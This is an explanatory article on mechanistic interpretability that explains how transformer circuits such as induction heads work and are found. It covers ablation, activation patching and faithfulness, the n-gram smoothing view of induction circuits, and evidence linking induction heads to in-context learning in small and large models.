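# Induction heads and other algorithmic circuits shared by toy models and large language models

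## What is a circuit in a language model, and when is it algorithmic?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training method, but the procedures it uses to make predictions form during training, in the values of millions or billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out these procedures from the weights and the network's internal activity. It mainly studies circuits, which are sets of connected model components that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as copying whatever followed a word the last time it appeared, picking the name that a sentence has not repeated, or adding two numbers. Researchers worked out several of these circuits in toy models, which are small enough, or have a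 simple enough task, to analyze almost completely, and then looked for them in large models.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and one unfinished sentence is enough to show how a transformer works: "Aunt Sally laughed, then Aunt". The likely next word is "Sally". (Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, use a similar Aunt Sally for the same purpose.)

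A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes small models whose list had about 50,000 entries. How a word is split can depend on what comes before it. "Ralph" with a space in front of it may be a single token, while the same name right after a quotation mark becomes "R" and "alph". We will assume the Aunt sentence has six tokens, one for each word and one for the comma.

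The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. It may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a block of MLP neurons (MLP is short for multilayer perceptron), and both add their results to the stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream $h$ after layer $\ell$ is

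$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can isolate what any single component added to it and remove that contribution.

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. Its calculation splits into two parts. The query-key part decides where to look: at the final "Aunt" the head computes a query vector, at every position so far it computes a key vector, and it scores each position by how well key and query line up. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Say the head ends up with a weight of 0.9 on "Sally". The output-value part decides what to copy: it multiplies the vector at "Sally" by a fixed matrix, scales the result by 0.9, and adds it to the stream at the final "Aunt". With $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$,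 and $x_j$ for the stream at $j$, the head adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

at position $i$, where $W_O W_V$ is the fixed matrix. In many heads the effect of that matrix is to raise the score of the very token the head drew on. By a summary statistic that Elhage and colleagues themselves call imperfect, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads of this sort. (Getting the weight onto "Sally", and not onto the first "Aunt", takes two heads in succession; the second of them is an induction head, which the next section explains.)

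MLP neurons work on each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function (in the original transformer, one that turns negative values into zero) and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. For example, a neuron might become active after words for relatives and favour first names. At the final "Aunt", it would favour "Sally", "Polly" and "Jane" equally. Real neurons are seldom so simple. Many respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses.

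After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. If "Sally" has a logit of 9 and "Polly" a logit of 5, the logit difference is 4, and "Sally" is about 55 times ($e^4$) as probable as "Polly".

### Finding a circuit and testing it

A large model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads and far more neurons, and most of them have little effect on the answer to any one prompt. Researchers find the ones that matter by interfering with them. The crudest method is ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its output with an average to see what the model then does worse. Using an average is often safer, because the rest of the network may never receive an output of zero from that component in normal operation.

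Activation patching is a more specific test, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose we run the model on "Aunt Polly laughed, then Aunt", save the output of one head, and then run the original sentence with the saved output in place of that head's own. If the prediction changes to "Polly", the head was carrying the name. In *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer this kind of intervention because it only gives the component values that some actual input would produce. They also stress that the choice of sentence to patch from largely defines the task. Patching from the Polly sentence tests for the name, whereas patching from "Uncle Sally laughed, then Aunt" would test for the match between the two Aunts. Patching every component in turn takes too long on large models, so many methods estimate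 the effects from gradients and check only the resulting circuit directly.

The usual check is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour on a task that remains when only the circuit is left working:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all ablated})}$$

Here $m$ is a score on the task, commonly the average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. As an invented example, suppose the full model scores 4.0 for "Sally" against "Polly". The score is 0.5 with every component ablated, perhaps because "Sally" is the more common name, and 3.3 with only the circuit left working. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

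A faithfulness score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. For circuits that handle garden-path sentences, whose opening words invite a wrong first reading, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 0.20 on one sentence type and 3.48 on another. In the second case, the circuit alone favoured its answer far more strongly than the whole model did, presumably because components outside the circuit reduce that preference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the score also changes with the ablation method, even for the most studied circuit in the literature, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

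Suppose we now ablate the Sally circuit and leave everything else running, and the score falls only to 2.6. By the same formula, the model has kept (2.6 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.6 of its behaviour without the circuit that supposedly explains it. Both results can be true if other components do the same job or take it over when the circuit is gone. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore measures what a circuit can support separately from how much the intact model depends on it. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary at the same time, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

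Some circuits do much better. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the MLP neurons that Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, uses to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". About 200 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests. They reproduced the preference on their own, and it almost disappeared without them. The sentences came from four simple templates, so this is a strong result about a narrow behaviour. It shows where the computation happens, but one could identify all 200 neurons without knowing what rule they follow.

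### The renaming test

A circuit is algorithmic if a person can state its rule in terms of positions, matches and quantities, without saying what the tokens mean. A quick test is to swap every token consistently for another and check whether the rule still holds.

If we replace each word with an arbitrary one, using "lamp" for "Aunt" and "seven" for "Sally", the sentence becomes "lamp seven under blue of lamp". The rule "find the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise whatever followed it" still works, because it gives "seven", the replacement for "Sally". The imagined neuron for relatives fails because "lamp" doesn't refer to a relative. A single prediction can therefore draw on both kinds of component, so it makes little sense to classify a whole prediction or model as algorithmic or not.

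Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, turned the same idea into a formal property. A model has it if, for every one-to-one swap $\pi$ of the vocabulary,

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p(\pi(x_1), \dots, \pi(x_n)).$$

If renaming the letters of a text consistently doesn't change a model's predictions, the model must give "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability. Researchers built such a model by giving each symbol a fresh random vector in every text. With enough context, it predicted English characters almost as well as an ordinary model, because it worked out which symbol stood for which character. A small extra network, trained on the model's internal activity, could recover the key of a substitution cipher with 99.6% precision by the end of a passage. A model's output can therefore pass the renaming test even when the model relies on English throughout,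 so the test must be applied to the stated rule of a circuit rather than to the model's output.

High accuracy on ordinary test items also doesn't show that a network has learned an abstract rule. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens, of the form ABA or ABB, after a single example. In one condition, each token appeared only as an A or only as a B. Those networks got nearly all ordinary test items right. But when Li and Webb swapped the internal representation of "A" for that of "B", the networks almost never changed their answer to the one the other rule would give, while networks trained with tokens in both roles did so 98% of the time. The networks trained with fixed roles had learned which token goes where. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*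 (2023) guards against this by training on one set of symbols and testing on another.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) in effect runs the renaming test inside large models, on the same ABA and ABB patterns. Wessel saved the outputs of the heads that carry the rule from a prompt with ten examples and patched them into a prompt with one example. In Llama 3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on ABA to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any tokens. In Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B, patches from a prompt with no shared tokens had only 69% and 52% of the effect of patches from a prompt with shared tokens. Actual circuits can therefore pass the renaming test in part, when some of what their heads carry is specific to the tokens.

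It helps to separate three grades of rule. A token-blind rule, such as copying, passes the renaming test outright.

Swapping tokens can break a mathematical rule such as addition. If we swap "3" and "7" everywhere, "3 + 5 = 8" becomes "7 + 5 = 8", which is false. A short table that gives each token its number fixes this. The rest is arithmetic, which someone can check without knowing anything about people. Copying and addition circuits are therefore both algorithmic by the definition above.

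A concept-dependent rule is one that nobody can state without human concepts. For example, a component might respond to sarcasm, which depends on a difference between what a speaker says and what the speaker means. No list of tokens captures that difference. One could write a list of job titles, but "nurse", "plumber" and "judge" belong on it because of how people divide up work. Very small networks contain such rules as well. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found a head that makes "nes" more likely after "Israel" and then "K", a rule that makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

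The border between the last two grades is blurry. Agreement ("The parents are") seems to fit better with the concept-dependent rules. It could be treated as a matching rule by supplying a table that sorts every noun into two classes, but the table would be long and only English grammar would explain it. The name of a task also doesn't determine its grade. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two sets of copying heads in the same models. When they ablated the heads that copy token by token, Llama-2-7b could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate words and supply synonyms. It paraphrased a literary sentence when asked to repeat it. Ablating the heads that copy whole word meanings impaired translation but not nonsense copying.

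### Why researchers start with toy models

GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with both attention heads and MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLP neurons. In models this simple, multiplying the weights together gives complete tables of which tokens each head links and what it then predicts, though even in a one-layer model a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. Toy models, unlike frontier models, are also cheap enough to train many times, so Li and Webb could vary the vocabulary from 50 tokens to 10,000, or remove part of the architecture, and see whether the same mechanism still formed.

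The drawback of studying a toy model is that it may not work the same way as the large models people care about. Li and Webb's small networks contained heads that label tokens as A or B, much like those in large models, but used an entirely different method for the next step, applying the rule to new tokens. Researchers therefore need to check each part of a circuit separately to find out whether small and large models share it.

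Faithfulness doesn't measure how much of a large model's computation such circuits cover, because researchers test it on prompts chosen to involve the circuit's task. A circuit could score a perfect 1 on those prompts and still play almost no part in the rest of what the model writes.

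## How does an induction head work?

To continue "Aunt Sally laughed, then Aunt", an induction head copies "Sally", the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The word "Sally" alone doesn't show what came before it, so the head can find it only if an earlier head has already stored information about the preceding word at that position. Elhage and colleagues found such a pair of heads in a two-layer model without MLP neurons and worked out from the weights how the two interact. They report that this seems to be the main way second-layer heads use first-layer heads in small models of this kind.

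### The two heads, step by step

In the sequence A B C A B D A, each letter can stand for any token. The model is at the last A and has to predict the next token. A has occurred twice before, and B followed it both times.

The work starts in the first layer with a previous-token head. At every position, this head puts most of its attention on the position just before, whatever token is there, and adds a copy of that token to the residual stream. The copy goes into different directions of the stream from the ones that hold the position's own token, so a later head can tell "this is B" apart from "the token before this was B". After the first layer, the stream holds both:

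| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | A | B | C | A | B | D | A |
| Copy of the previous token | – | A | B | C | A | B | D |
| Does the copy match the last A? | – | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

The induction head is in the second layer. Its query at position 7 comes from the token there, so it encodes "A". Its key at each position comes from the copy of the previous token stored there, so the keys at positions 2 and 5 also encode "A", even though the tokens there are B. The query matches only the keys at those two positions, so the head attends to them.

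The head then copies the tokens at positions 2 and 5, which are both B. The A's determine where the head attends but are not copied.

For example, suppose the head gives 0.45 of its attention to each of the two B's, and a full unit of attention on a token would raise that token's logit by 5. B's logit then rises by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which makes B about 90 times ($e^{4.5}$) more probable relative to any token whose logit the head doesn't change. Other components also affect the logits, so B may still not be the most probable next token.

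If the current token has not occurred before, as with D at position 6, no key matches. Elhage and colleagues found that the head then attends to a special token at the start of the text. The vector it copies from there is small, so the logits hardly change.

### Key composition

The link between the two heads is called key composition, or K-composition: the later head computes its keys from something an earlier head wrote. Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, as a list of zeros with a single 1. The part of the attention score that does the matching is then

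$$\text{score}(i, j) = t_i^\top\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}\, W_E .$$

$W_E$ turns a token into its starting vector, $W_{OV}$ is the previous-token head's copying matrix, and the induction head uses $W_{QK}$ to compare queries and keys. The subscript $j-1$ means that how much attention position $j$ receives depends on the token before it. If $W$ gives its highest scores to pairs of identical tokens, the head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and attends to the position after each one.

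Heads can also compose through their queries or their values. Elhage and colleagues measured all three by multiplying the relevant matrices of each pair of heads and comparing the size of the product with what random matrices would give. Only key composition stood out, between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. (A bug in their own software distorted the chart of these measurements, and they later added a corrected one.)

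Elhage and colleagues also checked whether the matrices match and copy tokens as this account requires. $W$ should give high scores to identical tokens, and the induction head's output should make the token it attends to more likely. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a set of tokens that raise one another's scores, so a matching or copying matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both measures. They had selected these heads for strong key composition, which doesn't explain the result, because strong composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues and the copying result doesn't depend on composition.

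Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research estimated how much of the heads' effect this simple account explains. His replication, published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), also used two-layer models without MLP neurons. He replaced each head's real attention with an idealised version and compared the result with ablating the head. For the previous-token head, perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the performance lost to ablation. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the start if there were none, recovered about 65%. Taking account of matches two tokens long recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained even in a toy model.

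### Why one attention layer is not enough

A first-layer head has no copies of previous tokens to use. The score it gives a position depends only on the token and position it attends from and the token and position it attends to. The right continuation is B for A B C D A and D for C B A D A. In both sequences, B is at position 2, D is at position 4 and the last A is at position 5. When the head attends from the last A, B's score is the same in both sequences, and so is D's, so the head can't favour B in the first and D in the second.

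A large enough layer could get round this. Some heads could record that A is at position 1 and others that B is at position 2, and later processing could put the two facts together. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that this becomes expensive as the text gets longer. Suppose a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision. To solve the task on every sequence of $n$ tokens, it needs

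$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

for some constant $C$. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed width are enough, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$ (provided the vocabulary has no more than $n$ tokens).

The proof uses the transformer to send a message. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to learn one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They build a sequence in which Bob places a marker before each of Alice's bits, using a question mark for the bit he wants and a zero for the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct continuation is the bit Bob wants. An attention head's output is one sum divided by another, and each sum splits into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's. Alice can therefore send her parts in a message of about $hmp$ bits, and Bob can finish the calculation. But because Alice doesn't know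 which bit Bob wants, the message must have at least $k$ bits to work every time. So $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $k$, and hence to the length of the sequence.

This argument doesn't apply to two-layer models, because the first layer can mix each of Alice's bits with the marker before it. Adding MLP neurons to a one-layer model doesn't get around the proof, which already allows any calculation on each position before and after the attention step. However, the next section describes an experiment in which one-layer models got much better at using context when each key could blend with the key before it.

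The theorem is about getting every sequence right, but a one-layer language model can still do well on some. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer heads that complete names like "Ralph" when the tokenizer has split them. At "R", such a head attends to an earlier, unsplit "Ralph" and predicts "alph". This resembles induction, but it works only because the single earlier token contains both "R" and "alph".

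The formal task also differs slightly from what the circuit does. Sanford and colleagues ask for the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, so after A B A C A the answer is C. The circuit above matches both earlier A's, so it would split its attention between B and C. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer designs, notes that the task has several variants.

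### How to find induction heads in a larger model

Multiplying out the weights is much harder in models with MLP neurons, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

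To measure a head's prefix-matching score, researchers draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeat the sequence four times, and put a start token in front. The score is the average attention from each token to the tokens that came right after it in earlier copies, averaged over ten such sequences. (The written recipe has "preceded" where it must mean "preceded by".) A perfect head scores 1 (*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, 2024), while a head that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would score only about 0.03.

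Chance affects scores much more in short texts. A model that can see only four tokens gives each one 0.25 of its attention on average, even if that attention is random. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) simulated random attention to find how high a score luck could produce. To count as better than random at the 1% level, a head needed a score of 0.72 with a context of four tokens, 0.35 with eight and 0.16 with sixteen.

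Random sequences make a better test than ordinary text. In "Barack Obama met reporters, and then Barack", a head that had only learned that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" would attend to the right token without matching the second "Barack" to the first. In a random sequence where "seven" happens to follow "lamp", that earlier occurrence is the only reason to predict "seven" after the next "lamp". This is in effect the renaming test from the previous section, applied to a single head.

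The test also takes little enough computation to run on very large models. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied it to every head of a model with 66 billion parameters, using 100 random sequences of between 25 and 223 different tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used random tokens to identify both parts of the circuit in GPT-2 small, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 (the number before the point is the layer) had the highest scores for attending to the previous token, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores. The previous-token heads are in earlier layers than these induction heads, as the mechanism requires.

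The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, and the head's effect on the logits is measured separately. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1. On ordinary text, this head helps with translation. One group of heads scores far above chance, but the scores form a continuum, so the cutoff for calling a head an induction head is partly a matter of choice.

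The score also doesn't identify the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 has a second way of doing induction, which composes through queries instead of keys. In our example, an earlier head at the last A would attend to the previous A's and copy their positions, 1 and 4, into the residual stream. The induction head would then shift those positions forward by one and attend to 2 and 5. The attention pattern and the score would be the same as with key composition. This second mechanism requires positional information in the residual stream, which is present in GPT-2 but not in the models that Olsson and colleagues trained. In their small attention-only models, the behavioural score agreed well with a measure of key composition computed from the weights.

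### What the circuit estimates when matches are rare

Repeated random sequences are an easy case because every earlier match is followed by the correct next token. In other text, a token may have been followed by several different tokens, or the last two tokens may each have appeared before but never as a pair. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) works out what probabilities an induction circuit can produce in such cases.

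They used sequences from Markov chains of order $k$, which are random sources where the last $k$ tokens alone determine the probabilities of the next one. Each sequence comes from a new chain, so a model can't memorise the probabilities and has to estimate them from the sequence itself. The obvious method, counting what followed the current context earlier, works poorly when the sequence is short. With a vocabulary of five tokens and $k = 2$, there are 25 possible contexts, so each turns up about once on average in a sequence of 32 tokens. Counting would then often give probability 1 to the token that came next that one time, and 0 to all the others.

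D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer attention circuit can compute a gentler estimate. If $x_T$ is the last token so far, the probability it gives to token $m$ is

$$p(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{s:\,x_s = m} w_s}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{s} w_s}, \qquad w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\,[\,x_{T+1-r} = x_{s-r}\,]\Big).$$

The sums run over every position $s$ with at least $k$ tokens before it, including the current position. The square bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Each position adds weight to the token it holds. That weight starts at 1 and is multiplied by $e^{\beta_r}$ for every token of the current context that also appears in the same place before $s$. If every $\beta_r$ is positive, an exact match has the largest weight, and a partial match has a weight between 1 and that maximum. The terms with $\kappa$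 appear only if the text opens with a beginning-of-sequence token.

The circuit that does this directly extends the one above. Its first layer has $k$ heads, which copy the tokens one place back, two places back, and so on up to $k$. A single second-layer head compares these copies with the current context and adds $\beta_r$ to the score for each match. The exponential comes from the softmax that every attention head applies to its scores.

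For A B C A B D A, with $k = 1$ and no beginning-of-sequence token, positions 2 to 7 count. Positions 2 and 5 follow an A, and both hold B. Positions 3, 4, 6 and 7 follow some other token and hold C, A, D and A. If $\beta = 3$, each match has weight $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and each non-match has weight 1, so

$$p(\text{B}) = \frac{2e^3}{2e^3 + 4} \approx 0.91 .$$

The remaining 0.09 is split among A, C and D, with A getting half. If $\beta = 0$, a match has weight 1 like every other position, so the probability of B is 2/6, or about 0.33, which is the frequency of B at those six positions. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of B approaches 1 and the circuit becomes the exact-match rule.

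Matches with a fixed weight get a smaller share of the attention in longer texts. If there were 400 non-matching positions instead of four, and none of them held B, the same two matches with weight $e^3$ would give B a probability of only 0.09. For the head to keep most of its attention on the matches, $\beta$ has to increase with the length of the text.

### Old smoothing methods in a new form

Engineers who built language models from word counts had the same trouble with rare contexts. They used smoothing, which moves some probability from word sequences seen in the data to unseen ones. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method, mixes estimates from long contexts, short contexts and no context in fixed proportions. D'Angelo and colleagues showed that the circuit's estimate without a beginning-of-sequence token is also a mixture of this kind. In our example with $\beta = 3$, the estimate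 from what followed A gives B a probability of 1 and has a weight of 86%. The overall frequency of B is one third and has a weight of 14%. The weighted sum gives B a probability of 0.91, as before.

The circuit's proportions, however, vary with the number of matches in the current text, so the longest context dominates if it has occurred often and drops out if it has never occurred. Katz back-off, another classical method, does something similar with an explicit rule, using the longest context that has been seen and otherwise a shorter one. The circuit can also use matches with gaps. Given "old red", it can draw on an earlier "old blue", where only the first word matches. The two classical methods can't do this because they shorten a context only by dropping its earliest words.

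A beginning-of-sequence token makes a different sort of smoothing possible. In the construction, its attention score is the same whatever the context is, and the vector it passes on gives every token in the vocabulary an equal share. Attention to it therefore works like a small number of imaginary observations, or pseudo-counts, of every token. With very large $\beta$ and a suitable $\kappa$, the estimate becomes

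$$p(m) = \frac{N(m) + \alpha}{N + \alpha |V|},$$

where $N(m)$ is how often $m$ has followed the current context, $N$ is how often the context has occurred with a successor, and $\alpha$ is the pseudo-count. With $\alpha = 1$ and a vocabulary of just A, B, C and D, our example gives B a probability of (2 + 1) / (2 + 4) = 0.5.

That is much more cautious than 0.91. If every possible set of next-token probabilities is equally likely beforehand, 0.5 is also the best estimate from only two observations. The circuit can get close to 0.5 without the extra token by using a smaller match weight. For $k = 1$, D'Angelo and colleagues derive the approximation $e^{\beta} = 1 + (T-2)/(\alpha |V|)$, where $T$ is the length of the sequence. For our seven tokens, this gives 2.25, which makes the probability of B 4.5 / 8.5, or about 0.53.

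### Do trained models do this?

The proof shows that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer models on chains with five tokens and $k = 2$, and measured how far each model's predictions were from the true probabilities. The circuit with hand-set weights and $\beta = 100$ behaved like plain counting and did badly on short sequences. When they adjusted $\beta$ to the sequence length, or added a beginning-of-sequence token, it came close to the best possible predictor. The trained models did about as well.

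D'Angelo and colleagues also tried chains in which contexts that end in the same token have similar successors, much as "red car" and "blue car" tend to lead to similar words. Pseudo-counts alone work poorly here because they ignore what similar contexts could add, and all the transformers clearly beat them at every pseudo-count tested. A version of the circuit with only two adjustable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, did as well as fully trained models. Training made $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$, so agreement on the most recent token counted for more than agreement on the older one. That fits how these chains work, although nobody has proved that it is the best setting.

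Most of these models were "disentangled" transformers, which have no MLP neurons and store each head's output in a separate slot instead of adding everything together. For the chains with similar contexts, D'Angelo and colleagues also trained a standard two-layer transformer, with MLP neurons and an ordinary residual stream. It developed the same structure, with first-layer heads that copied the tokens one and two places back and a second-layer head that spread its attention over full and partial matches.

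This is good evidence that the circuit isn't an artifact of the simplified design, with two reservations. One of the disentangled models started training with copying heads in its first layer, so it only had to learn the matching step. And the evidence about mechanism comes from weights and attention patterns, which provide less direct evidence than ablation or patching.

### From idealised transformers to language models

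In the same work, D'Angelo and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the second layer of a disentangled transformer can learn to match tokens only by testing whether they are the same. They assumed that the training data is symmetric, meaning that renaming all the tokens consistently never changes a sequence's probability. They also assumed that the weights start out symmetric (all zero, for example), that the first layer already copies previous tokens, and that training follows the gradient exactly. The second layer then can't treat A and B as similar while treating A and C as different, because nothing in the data or the starting weights distinguishes B from C.

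Language violates the symmetry assumption. "Obama" follows "Barack" far more often than "lamp" does, and a model predicts better if it learns this. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that induction heads in a language model only check whether tokens are identical. Scherlis found that even the heads in his small models did some fuzzy copying of tokens with similar meanings.

The formula doesn't apply directly to language models either. In the construction, the second-layer head's output is the list of probabilities. In a language model, a head's output only adds to the logits, as does every other component's, so two matches with weight $e^3$ would not make B 91% likely. D'Angelo and colleagues leave large models and natural text to future work. The evidence for induction heads in large models is still of the kind Olsson and colleagues collected, from attention and logits on repeated random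 tokens. Nobody has derived the existence of these heads from the weights, as Elhage and colleagues did for two-layer models.

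## How much in-context learning do induction heads account for?

In-context learning means using the prompt to make better predictions, with no change to the weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of it in transformers of every size. Later experiments have largely supported this for repeated text, but count against it for few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt.

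Researchers measure these two abilities differently. Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference, which is how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means the right token is typically about 1.5 times ($e^{0.4}$) as probable at position 500 as at position 50. To measure few-shot accuracy, researchers give the model a prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and count how often it continues correctly, here with "Cairo". The token-loss difference doesn't depend on which tasks researchers choose, but it doesn't isolate any particular ability.

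### The 2022 hypothesis

As part of the hypothesis, Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models contain circuits much like the two-layer one, but able to do more than exact copying. Such a circuit would find an earlier token similar to the current one and raise the probability of tokens similar to the one that followed it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) analyzed 34 transformers at many points during training. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference, which measures how much better a model predicts tokens late in the context than early ones, rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. It went from less than 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 and then stayed there. Heads with high prefix-matching scores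 appeared in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes.

Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change. Its effect on the model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* is what one would expect if the model had just learned induction. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

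Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because something else causes both, so the next step was to alter the architecture and see whether the jump moved. In "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key at a position with the key just before it:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The key at "Sally" can then include "Aunt" without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence about what limits very small models, but large models could still develop other methods of in-context learning later in training.

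The most direct evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, all in small models. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the phase change to the end of training. For most other heads, ablation seemed to increase the difference. Olsson and colleagues explain that when a model gets worse at ordinary prediction, it has more to gain from context. This is a weakness of the measure, because damaging a model can improve its score.

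For large models, the evidence consists of examples rather than ablations. The 13-billion-parameter model contained the translation head described in the previous section and another head that matched templates. The prompt for the second head consisted of lines made from four templates, such as a month followed by an animal, each ending in a colon and the number of its template. At the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which has the same template, rather than the line with "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. Both heads also met the definition of an induction head on random tokens.

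Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP neurons, and medium but only correlational for large models. The rival explanation they found most compelling was that other circuits combining several heads might form during the same phase change, and that these might matter more than induction heads in large models.

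One of their results already suggested that the token-loss difference misses something. After the phase change it was about 0.4 nats in every model, whether the model had two layers or 13 billion parameters. Larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks, so a measure that comes out the same for all of them can't be tracking that ability. (The large models did predict better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens.)

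### Ablating induction heads in larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated induction heads in two much larger open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about 10 of the 1,024 heads.

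Several of the tasks use abstract patterns. In one, the prompt contains four-letter strings labelled "Foo" if they repeat a pair of letters, like X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B labelled 91.3% of new strings correctly. Ablating the top 1% of induction heads reduced this to 59.7%, a loss of 31.6 percentage points. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by only 5.4 points. With 3% of heads ablated, accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. InternLM2-20B was less affected, losing at most 18.2 points from ablating 1%.

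Induction heads also mattered when the model had to match categories of words. In another task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The examples never included the query's own words, so matching them exactly couldn't help. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B scored 99.4%. It scored 96.2% without the top 1% of induction heads and 69.4% without the top 3%, compared with 98.3% without a random 3%.

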